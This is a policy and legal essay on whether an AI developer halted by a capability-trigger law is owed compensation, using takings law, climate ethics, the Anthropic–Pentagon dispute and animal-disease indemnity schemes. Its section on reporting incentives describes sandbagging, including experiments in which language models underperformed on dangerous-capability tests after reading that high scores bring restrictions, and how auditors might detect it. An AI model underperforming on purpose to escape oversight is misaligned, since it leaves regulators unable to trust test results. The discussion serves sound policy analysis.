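One reply draws on Formula 1, where all the drivers slow down behind a safety car when officials wave the yellow flag, and nobody may overtake. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry's mood in August to this, while admitting that the companies had no formal agreement. No driver has a right to win, but a driver could fairly object if the officials slowed only the car in front. Similarly, Alder can object to a rule that changes the order of the race, even though it could not object if Birch overtook it with a better model.

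I would not take the comparison with a motor race further, because a race is held to decide who finishes first, while the public has little reason to care whether Alder or Birch sells the better model. It does have reason to care if the less careful company wins, but that is a concern about safety. Alder's claim for compensation should therefore count the months and money it loses to the halt, but not the value of being first.

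Premise 4 is true when a rival stops for less time, but profiting from someone else's burden is not necessarily wrong. If inspectors close a restaurant for a week, the one next door gets more customers and owes nothing for them. Birch did not ask for Alder's halt, and customers who switch to Birch are making an ordinary choice.

The safety method is different, because Birch would be using something Alder made at its own expense. Philosophers disagree about whether people owe anything for benefits they never requested. The NCCHPP briefing describes a narrow view on which obligations of reciprocity arise only from practices people have joined voluntarily. Lawrence Becker, the philosopher the briefing draws on most, holds that reciprocity is needed precisely for the obligations nobody chose, since agreements already cover the rest. He also thinks the return should match the giver's sacrifice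 rather than the receiver's benefit. Birch would then owe a share of what the method cost Alder to develop, which could be far less than the value of four months at the frontier.

Climate ethics can supply a ceiling on that payment. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, concludes that people who caused harm without any way of knowing it should pay, but only up to the amount they gained from the harmful activity. Applying this limit to Birch adapts the argument loosely, because Birch has done Alder no harm. But a limit that protects people who caused harm in ignorance should also protect a company that did nothing wrong.

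### The leader knew the rule

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because the leader may have accepted the risk. If the law set the trigger two years ago, Alder hired its staff and raised its money knowing that the first company to cross it would have to stop. Its investors could have factored the risk of a halt into the price they paid. Holm's argument includes a matching exception for people who have waived their right not to be harmed.

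A company that campaigned for the rule is in an even weaker position, and Amodei has asked Congress for capability thresholds. He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Nobody owes Anthropic compensation for losses it volunteered to bear.

But a company can know about a rule without agreeing to it. If a city announced a double tax on left-handed shopkeepers, they could plan for it and would still have every right to object. With advance notice, Alder can't complain that the loss was unforeseeable, but it can still complain that Birch got off more lightly. And if a legal trigger changed as often as Anthropic's threshold for automated research has, companies would have no real notice, because they couldn't know where they would have to stop.

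The argument therefore supports only part of its conclusion. Alder has little claim to the profits of a model that it cannot yet make safe, but it has a good claim to help in meeting the condition for restarting, and to terms no harsher than those Birch gets later. If Alder stops for six months and Birch for two, any compensation should cover only the four-month difference. Whether a court would award even that depends on the law about public burdens.

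### Three principles and their different payers

If someone should pay, the literature on climate change offers three principles for choosing who: polluter pays, beneficiary pays and ability to pay (Mintz-Woo and Leroux 2021, *What do climate change winners owe, and to whom?*). In the climate case, all three point largely to the same rich countries, which burned the most fuel, gained the most from it and have the most money, but in the case of a halt they point to different parties.

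Under the polluter-pays principle, Alder itself should bear the cost of its halt. Caney separates the duty to cut back on harmful activity from the duty to protect people against harm already on its way, and a halt is a form of cutting back. A factory that has to reduce its emissions bears the cost of doing so. Alder also can't plead the ignorance that complicates the climate case, since frontier developers publish warnings about their own products, and Anthropic's S-1 lists human extinction among the risks. But Birch and Cedar are adding to the same danger. If the principle were applied thoroughly, every frontier developer would pay according to its contribution, perhaps measured by the scale of its training, and Alder would pay the largest share rather than the full cost.

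Under the beneficiary-pays principle, taxpayers would contribute because the public gains safety, and rivals would contribute because they gain time. But Cedar, the rival that gains the most, is outside the rule, and nobody can make it pay. Birch gains very little if it serves a full six-month halt, so it should owe very little.

The ability-to-pay principle assigns costs by wealth, regardless of what each party did. Shue illustrates it with three parties whose incomes are $9,000, $3,000 and $900. Charging each party one third of its income would leave the poorest with $600, less than the $750 it needs to survive. A flat levy on AI developers could likewise push a small company below what it needs to survive while barely affecting a giant such as Google, which would add to the concentration that Allyn's critics fear. The ability-to-pay principle would instead place most of the cost on governments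 and the largest companies, which may well include Alder.

Caney combines principles. Polluters pay what they can fairly be asked to pay, and the wealthy cover the remainder, with those whose wealth came from endangering the climate paying a larger share. If the same approach were applied to a halt, Alder would pay to make its own model safe. The other frontier developers would cover Alder's extra loss from stopping for longer than they did, in proportion to their means, before taxpayers contributed. This order seems right, because a company that grew rich in the same race has a weaker case for keeping its money than a taxpayer who took no part in it. But Cedar's share would remain unpaid, and somebody would have to decide whether Birch or the public should cover it.

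### Four hard cases

Suppose that Alder crosses the trigger on January 1 and Birch on January 8, and that each stops for six months. Both companies lose about the same amount, so Alder is owed nothing for having been halted a week earlier. Paying Alder for being first would be absurd, particularly as the order might depend on which company had scheduled its tests earlier. But if the regulator let Birch resume after one month, Alder would end up nearly five months behind a company it had led by a week. Alder's claim would then be about as strong as such claims get, entirely because of the regulator's leniency toward Birch. The sensible remedy for two companies this close is to hold them to the same condition and the same length of halt.

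In another case, Birch also reached the capability in January, but its testers gave the model little time and poor tools, so the results looked safe. Alder tested thoroughly and had to stop. Alder was no more dangerous than Birch, so the objection that the leader deserves its burden as the source of the danger doesn't apply. Alder was singled out because it produced information that everyone needed.

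Reciprocity applies more directly here than in any other version of the story. *Data Sharing During Pandemics* quotes a definition under which people owe a fitting response to someone whose action aims at a public good and carries a cost or risk. Indonesia offers a partial precedent. It gave flu specimens to an international surveillance network, and two scholars cited by NCCHPP argued that this earned it an equal place among those who benefited, including access to affordable vaccines. Alder should first ask for Birch to be tested just as thoroughly. If Birch fails, it should stop at once and pay for the months it gained, because that gain was not innocent if Birch skimped on the tests.

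A rival might also have copied the leader's model, by stealing the weights or by training on its outputs in breach of its terms. Under Shue's principle about contribution, a party that has taken an unfair advantage should carry extra burdens at least equal to that advantage, and this applies to the rival almost as written. The rival also cannot claim that it gained its position fairly, which is Caney's distinction between clean and dirty wealth. If Birch is the thief and the copy is past the trigger, the halt should cover Birch from the day it acquired the copy, and a court can order it to pay.

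If Cedar is the thief, Alder's claim to compensation is harder to defend. The dangerous model is now running in a country without the rule, so halting Alder protects people much less, and premise 1 begins to fail. Alder could use this to argue for ending the halt, but it could not easily argue that the public should pay for the theft, especially if its own poor security had let the thieves in. An early forum debate, *AI pause will likely backfire*, includes the objection that a lone halt "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". Theft by Cedar would be a clear example, and paying Alder would not correct it.

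Finally, suppose that Alder's own testers reported in November that the next training run would probably cross the trigger and that the company's security was not ready, and Alder went ahead anyway. This matters more than ignoring general warnings about AI, which every frontier developer has heard and carried on despite. Alder is no longer comparable to the patient who caught flu on the bus, and is more like the thrill-seeker in the Ebola hospital. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's standard for harms caused by AI, which is that companies should answer for them when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility "apportioned based on fault". By that standard Alder should bear the whole cost of its halt.

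Alder would still keep some claims. The government should help it secure its model, just as hospitals treat patients who ignored medical advice, because everyone is safer if Alder succeeds. Birch should still have to meet the same condition when it crosses. If Alder deserves punishment for going ahead, a court can fine it after a hearing, but keeping its chips idle once the model is safe would punish it without one.

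## When the law owes payment to a halted business

In an American court, Alder's claim would rest on the last clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". In a simple case, a state builds a road across a farm and pays the farmer. A regulation can also count as a taking if it restricts the use of property severely enough, even though the owner keeps the property. The remedy is usually money, so Alder could win and still have to stay halted.

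No American court appears to have decided a takings claim over a halt to AI training. The leading cases concern boats, buildings, land and trees, so applying them to Alder means adapting them.

### Four American cases

Alder's lawyers would probably begin with *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A shipbuilder had defaulted on a contract for 11 navy boats, and the government took over 10 unfinished hulls and the materials. The builder still owed money to its suppliers, who had liens under Maine law, meaning a right to recover the debt from the boats and materials. But nobody can enforce a lien against federal property. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens and must pay the suppliers what those liens had been worth. In the opinion's best-known sentence, the Court wrote that the Fifth Amendment bars the government "from forcing some people alone to bear public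 burdens" that in fairness the whole public should bear.

That is nearly the moral argument for sharing burdens, but the facts of the case were narrower. The suppliers won because the government had destroyed their liens "for its own advantage" and ended up with the boats. A government that merely halts Alder acquires nothing. Alder would have a much better case if officials took a copy of the halted model for an intelligence agency or ran their own work on Alder's idle chips.

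Judges test most regulations by the method of *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owner of Grand Central Terminal wanted to put an office building on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The U.S. Supreme Court admitted that it had never found a "set formula" for deciding when fairness requires payment, but it named three factors:

- how much the rule costs the owner
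- how far it upsets "distinct investment-backed expectations"
- what kind of action the government took, since a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than a program "adjusting the benefits and burdens of economic life"

The Court did not say how much weight to give each factor. Penn Central lost, partly because it could still earn a reasonable return from the station. The city also let it transfer the unused building rights to nearby sites, and New York's highest court had considered those rights valuable compensation.

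Other owners have lost with far more at stake. In the same opinion, the Court cited a town safety ordinance that shut down a gravel pit in operation since 1927, and a wartime order that closed gold mines to free skilled miners for other mining work. The gold mines stayed shut for almost three years, and the government owed their owners nothing, even though the mines were not dangerous. The gold mine case is probably the closest American precedent to a training halt, and it counts against Alder.

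The law protects dangerous property even less. Cedar rust is a fungus that lives on red cedar trees. It damages apple orchards but not the cedars that carry it, as Fischel (2004) explains in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*. Virginia's state entomologist ordered landowners to cut down many infected cedars to save nearby orchards. The owners could recover the cost of felling and keep the wood, but the state paid nothing for the standing trees or for the fall in the land's value. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It reasoned that the state would also have been making a choice if it had done nothing and let the orchards suffer.

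Alder has a weaker claim to payment than the tree owners, because they had done nothing wrong and Alder built the dangerous model itself. But Virginia's rule for protecting orchards did not single out one farmer's infected trees and leave the same infection on the next farm. A leader-only halt would do something like that if Birch had an equally capable model that the regulator never tested.

A halt is also temporary, at least on paper, as was the development ban in *Tahoe-Sierra*. The agency that protects Lake Tahoe could not finish its land-use plan by the deadline, so it stopped development until the plan was ready, as ELR's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) recounts. The ban lasted 32 months, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Supreme Court Bolsters Land-Use Planning in Historic Property Rights Case* (2002). Landowners argued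 that the agency had taken all use of their land for those months and therefore automatically owed them payment.

In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected, by six votes to three, the claim that a temporary ban on development automatically requires payment. It refused to treat the period of the ban as a separate piece of property that the government had taken in full, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended. The Court thought that any rule requiring governments to pay for every delay should come from legislatures. But the decision rejected only the automatic claim. *Celebrating Tahoe-Sierra*, a law-journal article broadly pleased with the outcome, cautions that a temporary restriction may still be a partial taking that requires payment. The Court also suggested that a moratorium of more than a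 year might deserve special skepticism.

### A cream substitute, reactors and coal plants

French judges have been more willing to compensate a business for losses caused by a valid law. In 1934 France banned cream substitutes that were not made entirely from milk, to protect its dairy industry. The company La Fleurette had to stop making Gradine, a substitute made from milk, peanut oil and egg yolks. The law did not name the company, but the loss fell almost entirely on it. In January 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ordered the state to compensate La Fleurette. The court found nothing to suggest that parliament had meant the company to bear such an unusual burden, and held that the community had to bear it because it served the general interest. French lawyers call this principle equality before public burdens.

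Alder would like to be treated like La Fleurette, a single firm hit by a general law. But the judges in that case also noted that nobody had alleged that La Fleurette's product, Gradine, was a danger to health; the dairy farmers just wanted less competition. In 2005 the Conseil d'État restated the test, limiting payment to harm that is grave, special and beyond the ordinary risks of the business. If the trigger for a halt had been law for two years, being halted would be close to an ordinary risk of training frontier models.

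Germany did pay the owners of a dangerous technology, nuclear power. A 2002 law allotted each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity to generate before it closed. In late 2010, parliament raised these amounts by the equivalent of 12 more years of operation on average. The next year, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, it reversed the increase and set a closing date for every reactor. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the 2011 changes in December 2016. It held that there was no expropriation, because the state had acquired nothing, and that the companies had no right to payment for losing the extra years, which they had done nothing to earn.

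They won on two narrower points. The fixed dates left Vattenfall and RWE unable to generate part of their 2002 allotment, while their competitors could use practically all of theirs. The court also protected investments owners had made in their plants between the extension and its reversal, because parliament had encouraged them to rely on the extension. In March 2021, ten years after the law, the government agreed to pay four companies about 2.4 billion euros, most of it to Vattenfall and RWE.

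A 2019 Dutch law banned coal in power stations from 2030, even in plants that had opened only a few years earlier. RWE and Uniper, which owned some of the plants, sued for compensation and lost. In November 2022 the district court in The Hague accepted that the ban interfered with their property but found it proportionate. The court reasoned that the companies could have foreseen, when they decided to build, that the state might restrict carbon emissions, and that they had about ten years to earn money from coal or convert the plants to another fuel. An older plant near Amsterdam, which the same law closed almost immediately, did receive compensation.

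Danger alone doesn't explain who got paid. The German reactor companies were compensated and the Dutch coal plant owners were not, although the reactors were more dangerous in the sense that matters here. The German companies had a quantity of electricity written into law and had spent money at parliament's invitation. The Dutch owners had no comparable promise and plenty of warning. In the United States, the boat suppliers recovered because the government kept the property. La Fleurette won without a promise or a government that profited, because its product was harmless and it bore almost all of the burden. Alder can't claim to be harmless once it has crossed the trigger, so it would need to show that the government had broken a promise or used its property.

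### A halt of 90 days

Suppose Congress requires any developer that crosses the trigger to stop training for 90 days, and Alder crosses it a year after the law takes effect. All three *Penn Central* factors would probably go against Alder. The cost would be small relative to the company's resources. At the rate Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, idling all of its research computing for 90 days would waste about $4.8 billion, less than 4 percent of its cash. Alder would also have had a year to plan for the halt, and the government would be restricting a dangerous activity without taking anything over. The halt would last less than a tenth as long as the Tahoe moratorium.

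Alder's best reply is that a frontier model doesn't keep its value through a halt the way a lakeside plot does through a 32-month building ban. A model that was the best in the world in January may be ordinary by April if Birch has carried on, and lifting the halt does not restore the lost earnings. The Court's reason for excusing temporary bans on building is therefore weaker for AI. A judge might reasonably count this loss under the first factor, especially if Alder's lead had been only two or three months.

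But most of that loss is lost business, which American law protects poorly. The Supreme Court remarked in a 1999 case that a company's assets are property, but doing business and making a profit are not. In 1992 it had warned that new regulation might make movable goods, though not land, worthless to their owners. Alder could keep its weights and chips throughout the halt and sell its existing models. It would mainly lose its position, to which it has no more legal right than moral right.

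European courts would probably be no more generous. Under the French test, Alder would have to show that the harm was grave and went beyond the ordinary risks of its business. A German court would ask whether Alder had relied on something the state had said, and a Dutch court would ask whether Alder could have foreseen the halt. A year's notice of a 90-day stop makes all these arguments difficult.

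### A halt with no end date

Alder's claim gets stronger as its losses mount, particularly after the first year, but how much stronger depends on the condition for restarting. If Alder can meet the condition through its own efforts, the government will argue that Alder controls the length of the halt. That argument fails if the condition is RAND's highest security standard and the government refuses to help, because the halt would then be permanent in practice.

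In that situation Alder would compare itself to the coal company that won *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922). The company had sold the surface of some land but kept the right to mine the coal beneath it. Pennsylvania then banned mining that would make houses sink. This made the coal commercially impracticable to mine, and the Supreme Court held that the state had gone too far. A court might see a data center built solely for training the same way if nobody could ever lawfully train in it. But the comparison works only if the chips have no other profitable use, and they can usually run finished models for customers.

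Alder would have a better claim if the regulator changed its conditions than if meeting them merely took a long time. Suppose the regulator approves Alder's security plan in writing, Alder spends $2 billion building to that plan, and the regulator then demands something else. Alder's spending would resemble the German investments made between the extension and its reversal. In Germany, Alder might recover the wasted part of the $2 billion, but not the lost profits from its next model. American courts would be harder to persuade, but a written approval is much better evidence of an investment-backed expectation than a general hope that the rules would stay the same. Frequent revisions to the trigger would also strengthen Alder's claim.

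Alder would also have a promising claim if a regulator required it to hand over the safety technique that ended its halt so that Birch could restart sooner. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected when the Environmental Protection Agency used its test data to judge competitors' applications and disclosed some of the data to the public. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that disclosing the data or using it to judge competitors' applications could be a taking if the agency had promised confidentiality when it received the data. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after a new law had warned companies how the agency would use it.

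If a law announced in advance that AI developers must share their safety methods, the government would probably owe Alder nothing for sharing them, but it might owe Alder the methods' value if a regulator collected them in confidence and then passed them to Birch. How the law is drafted could therefore matter far more financially than any payment for idle chips.

The government could also argue that nobody ever had a right to put the public in such danger. This argument would be strongest if tests plainly showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. It would be weaker if the tests were ambiguous, as Anthropic's biology tests were, or if the model had crossed a threshold for speeding up research, where the danger depends on what may come next. Cases like *Miller* give legislators plenty of room to act on uncertain evidence, but judges would probably ask for more proof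 from a regulator that keeps a developer idle for years.

### A general rule with one target

Alder might object more to being the only company halted than to the halt itself. The Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws, but a court will usually uphold an economic regulation if the distinction it draws has any rational basis. A measured difference in capability easily meets that standard.

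The Supreme Court was once stricter. In 1957 it struck down an exemption in an Illinois licensing law for the money orders of one named company, American Express (U.S. Supreme Court, *Morey v. Doud*). It overruled that decision in 1976, in a case about a New Orleans food-cart ban that exempted long-established vendors.

A single target can still sue if officials deliberately and without rational reason treat it worse than others in the same position. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2000, in a case where a village had demanded a wider strip of land from one homeowner than from her neighbors. To use that rule, Alder would need evidence that Birch had also crossed the trigger, and that evidence might not exist if the regulator had tested only Alder. A statute that halted Alder by name would raise another problem, because the Constitution forbids legislatures to punish anyone without trial.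 The government would have to show that the halt was meant to prevent harm rather than to punish.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that might sabotage sensitive systems, and told military contractors to stop all business with it.

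In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as the only thing that set Anthropic apart. The government's conduct also didn't suggest much fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security if it did not give way, and the day after the formal designation a senior official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The law required the department to find that no milder measure was reasonably available, but the court found no record that it had considered any. Judge Rita Lin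 vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026).

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), upheld a parallel exclusion under a different statute by two votes to one. The statute in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, whereas this one covers "any person" who may manipulate a product so as to disrupt its use. The majority thought Anthropic fell within the second definition because the restrictions it builds into Claude had stopped the model from doing some tasks that government users requested. The majority also found that the department had given prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

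The different statutes explain some of the conflict, but the courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was responding to a supplier that had refused an essential contract term.

The technology industry association CCIA calls the September decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

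Neither decision would settle a dispute over a training halt. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the government's choice of what to buy, and customers are largely free to turn suppliers away. A halt would stop Alder from training a model for anyone. Lin drew this distinction when she treated the measures against Anthropic as an exercise of sovereign power, where courts defer to the government less than when it acts as a customer. But the September ruling suggests that an official who wants to single out a developer will have an easier time under a broadly worded law. A halt law would be harder to abuse if it set a numerical trigger, required the same tests of every frontier developer, and gave the company a hearing before the halt or within days of it.

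A quick ruling would matter more to Alder than compensation. Anthropic sued on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, well within the length of a 90-day halt, while the German power companies waited a decade for their money. But Lin's orders lifted the restrictions without compensating Anthropic for the harm, and the company had feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Nolan reports that Anthropic has since told investors the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

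Alder could face the same gap. American courts generally award compensation for a taking only when the government acted lawfully, and the federal government is immune from most claims for damages when a regulation is unlawful. If a regulator halted Alder out of spite, a judge might let it restart within weeks, but nobody would have to compensate it for the lost weeks unless Congress had provided for that in the law.

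## How penalties and payments change what developers report

A legislature could choose to pay Alder even though a court probably would not order it to. One reason to pay, apart from fairness, is that it could make developers more willing to report. The regulator will usually learn from the developer that a model has crossed the trigger, and the developer then has to stop.

Alder could avoid the halt by postponing the relevant tests, skimping on them, or describing an ambiguous result as reassuring. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might even deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research, a practice called sandbagging.

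Alder could also keep its model just below the trigger. If the model really is less capable, this is a good outcome, because it protects the public without a halt. Alder evades the rule only if it lowers the test score but leaves the dangerous ability in place, for example by splitting the ability between two models that each pass the test alone.

### The price of an honest report

Suppose Alder has run the tests and knows that its model has crossed. A halt would cost it D, counting idle chips, lost sales and lost lead, and it would receive compensation of C. If Alder concealed the result, the regulator would catch it with probability q and fine it F. Reporting costs Alder D − C and concealing costs it qF on average, so a company that cares only about money will report if

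C ≥ D − qF

Suppose D is $3 billion, q is 0.3 and F is $5 billion. These figures are invented, though D is of the same order as what 90 idle days would have cost Anthropic. The expected fine is $1.5 billion, so Alder reports only if the payment covers at least the remaining $1.5 billion of D. If the payment exceeded $3 billion, Alder would profit from being halted and might cross the trigger on purpose. C must therefore be between $1.5 billion and $3 billion.

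Better detection lowers the payment needed:

| Chance of catching concealment (q) | Expected fine (qF) | Lowest payment that makes reporting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 30% | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 60% | $3 billion | nothing |

Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of detection reduces the compensation needed by $500 million, so a government could spend a good deal on inspectors and still save money. The AI Futures Project suggests giving auditors the same access as employees, so that the auditors could train a model further on the tested tasks to see whether a hidden ability emerges. It also suggests automated auditors that would review a company's research for signs that it is training models to deliberately underperform on tests.

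At a 30 percent chance of detection, raising the fine to $10 billion would also work, and would make payment unnecessary. Anthropic could pay that out of its cash, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt, and threatening to fine a company more than it owns doesn't deter it any further.

The formula omits that a developer caught concealing a result would also have to stop. The developer would lose D as well as F, so concealment would cost 0.3 × $8 billion, or $2.4 billion, on average, and a payment of $600 million would be enough. But Alder might conceal the result for a year before being caught and use that year to extend its lead, so $600 million is probably too low.

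The formula also assumes that Alder has tested its model. Suppose it has not, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model has crossed. With a payment of $2 billion, a halt would still leave Alder $1 billion worse off, so testing and reporting honestly would cost it $200 million on average, plus the cost of the tests. If the law fines only companies that hide a result they know about, not testing costs nothing, so Alder will avoid testing at any payment below D, even though it would have reported the result once it had one.

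The law could solve this by requiring the tests, or by fining developers for any unreported crossing, whether or not they knew of it. Under such a fine, not testing would cost Alder 20 percent of the $1.5 billion expected fine, or $300 million, and testing would save money if the tests cost less than $100 million.

Agricultural economists have studied the same problem in livestock disease. Fraser (2016), in *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, cites a modeling study of livestock tuberculosis in New Zealand, which found that ending compensation would make farmers work harder to control the disease in their herds but test less where testing was voluntary.

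### What developers and models have done so far

Leading developers have reported unwelcome results without being paid for it, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber capabilities and Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research. But neither report set off a six-month halt. These cases suggest that companies are honest when D is small, as the formula predicts. The cases are poor evidence of what a company would do with $3 billion at stake.

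Published evidence of a frontier developer deliberately understating a dangerous capability is hard to find. The AI Futures Project forecasts such sandbagging based on companies' incentives, and is fairly optimistic that auditors could detect it.

There is more evidence about the models themselves. Experiments since 2024 have shown that researchers can prompt or train a language model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while it performs normally on other tests. In some experiments, models underperformed without being told to, after reading that a high score would lead to restrictions. The researchers contrived these situations, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in real tests.

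A fine cannot deter a model from underperforming, but it affects whether the company investigates a suspiciously low score. Alder would have little reason to investigate a result that let it keep training. Asking Alder what it knows would therefore not be enough, and the regulator would need outsiders who can examine the model directly.

### When payment makes developers careless

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. It begins well before the halted developer receives any compensation. Few companies would deliberately cross a trigger to collect the payment, but many might stop paying for precautions that would keep them from crossing it before they were ready.

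Suppose Alder could spend $250 million to train in smaller steps and test after each one, reducing the chance of an unplanned crossing by 20 percentage points. If Alder reports honestly, the precaution saves it 20 percent of D − C. With a payment of $2 billion, that saving is $200 million, less than the precaution costs, so Alder skips it. The payment must be at least $1.5 billion to make reporting worthwhile and at most $1.75 billion to make the precaution worthwhile, a much narrower range than before.

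If the precaution costs $400 million, no payment would lead Alder both to take it and to report a crossing. Alder would take the precaution only if C were $1 billion or less, and with a payment that small it would conceal a crossing. Raising the chance of detection from 30 to 40 percent would solve the problem, because Alder would then report a crossing for $1 billion.

Fraser found a similarly narrow range for a farmer with a herd worth 100. Precautions costing 10 raise the chance of avoiding disease from 55 to 75 percent. The farmer can sell sick animals quietly for 50, with a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined. At a payment of 43, the farmer takes precautions but hides any disease. At 46 the farmer takes precautions and reports disease, and at 52 the farmer reports it but no longer takes precautions. The best payment is therefore less than half the healthy herd's value. Fraser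 was responding to two economists, Hennessy and Wolf, who had concluded that one flat payment could not encourage both precautions and reporting. His example shows that it sometimes can, but a regulator would have to know each farm's risks quite precisely to set it correctly.

It may be easier to use separate tools to encourage reporting and care. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) proposes fines to make farmers report and payments designed to make them careful. The payments could, for example, cover less of each additional loss, so that farmers bear part of it, as they would with an insurance deductible. In Alder's case, a heavy fine for concealment would secure the report, and the government could then keep the compensation low or withhold it from a developer that had neglected its precautions.

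### Paying farmers for culled poultry

The U.S. Department of Agriculture compensates farmers on a large scale for poultry destroyed to control highly pathogenic avian influenza, a bird flu that spreads quickly and can wipe out a flock. It pays only for birds that are still alive when officials count them. A farmer who waits a few days before reporting will have fewer live birds and receive less money, so the scheme rewards early reporting without anyone having to prove a delay.

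The scheme did less to encourage precautions, according to the department's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (Federal Register, 2024). In the outbreak of 2014 and 2015, the department initially paid in full whether or not a farm had a plan for keeping the virus out. From 2016, larger farms had to state that they had such a plan and were following it, and from 2018, state officials checked the paperwork at least every two years. No farm failed these audits, yet in the outbreak that began in 2022, 67 commercial sites were infected at least twice, including 19 that were infected three or more times.

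By November 2024 the department had paid $227 million for birds at these 67 sites. Response costs brought the total to $296 million, about a fifth of the $1.4 billion the outbreak had cost. These sums seem to include the first infection at each site, so the repeat infections alone cost less.

Under a rule that took effect on December 31, 2024, a farm that has had the virus must pass an audit, normally in person, before it restocks, and a remote one every six months afterwards, to stay eligible for payment. Farms near an outbreak must pass an audit, usually by video, before bringing in more birds. The department said it didn't want producers to neglect precautions on the assumption that it would keep covering their losses. It issued the rule without first consulting the public, and APHIS (2025), the USDA agency that runs the scheme, reopened it for comments the following March.

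It is unclear how much of the problem was moral hazard. Wild birds were the main source of infection, and the department concedes that even a farm with perfect precautions can be infected again. Previously infected farms that had volunteered for an audit showed no sign of a new infection within 180 days of restocking, but farmers who volunteer are probably more careful than the rest. The clearest case of carelessness was a producer who had avoided the required audits and then had six sites infected in the same area.

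The paper audit that nobody failed is the most useful warning for AI. A law that paid Alder only if it had a written security policy would repeat the mistake, because writing a policy is easy. Inspectors would have to check whether Alder followed it. The government could also pay for precautions directly, as USDA does by covering up to 75 percent of the cost of fixing the most serious faults on farms that the virus has not reached. Paying part of Alder's security costs before it crossed the trigger would make a long halt less likely without rewarding Alder for crossing it.

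Compensation also has to arrive quickly. In Vietnam, farmers interviewed for *The Perceived Value of Passive Animal Health Surveillance* said they had waited from several months to more than a year for their money. Many had bought feed on credit and had to repay it within two to four months, so they preferred to sell their birds. *An Assessment of the Economic Impacts of the 2019 African Swine Fever* describes similar delays in Vietnam's payments for pigs, and rules that kept changing. A halted developer still has to pay for computing power. If it had to wait ten years for compensation, as the German reactor owners did, the promise of it would give the developer very little reason to report.

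Easy access to a regulator may also affect whether developers report. In *Norwegian farmers' vigilance in reporting sheep showing scrapie-associated signs*, 87 percent of farmers rated government compensation as important or very important to reporting a brain disease in their flocks, and 88 percent said the same of easy access to an official vet. These are opinions rather than observed behavior, but they suggest Alder would report more readily to a regulator whose staff it knew and could consult early.

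### South Africa reports a new variant

South African scientists announced the discovery of Omicron, a new variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, on November 24, 2021. South Africa was not paid for reporting it. In the three weeks after the announcement, governments issued 221 national travel policies against South Africa and six neighboring countries, according to a Georgetown University study covered in Tourism Update's *Southern Africa hit hardest by Omicron restrictions*. The study found that governments rarely tied their measures to specific criteria.

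South Africa's foreign ministry called the travel bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in a statement quoted by Quartz. The head of the World Health Organization said the system "disincentivises countries from alerting others", as the South China Morning Post's *Omicron puts travel bans and vaccines inequity front and centre* reported. The mayor of Cape Town suggested that the government should have waited until it knew more before announcing the variant, according to African Arguments' *Rich countries can't feign shock if the next variant goes undetected*.

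No study appears to have measured whether the bans made any country slower to report. The mayor complained that South Africa had been punished for detecting variants before, yet the country still reported Omicron, which suggests that the effect may be modest. But South Africa could not have hidden the variant for long, since travelers would soon have carried it to other countries with laboratories, so q in the model was close to 1. Alder's test results are much easier to hide, so Alder would probably respond more strongly to a penalty for reporting.

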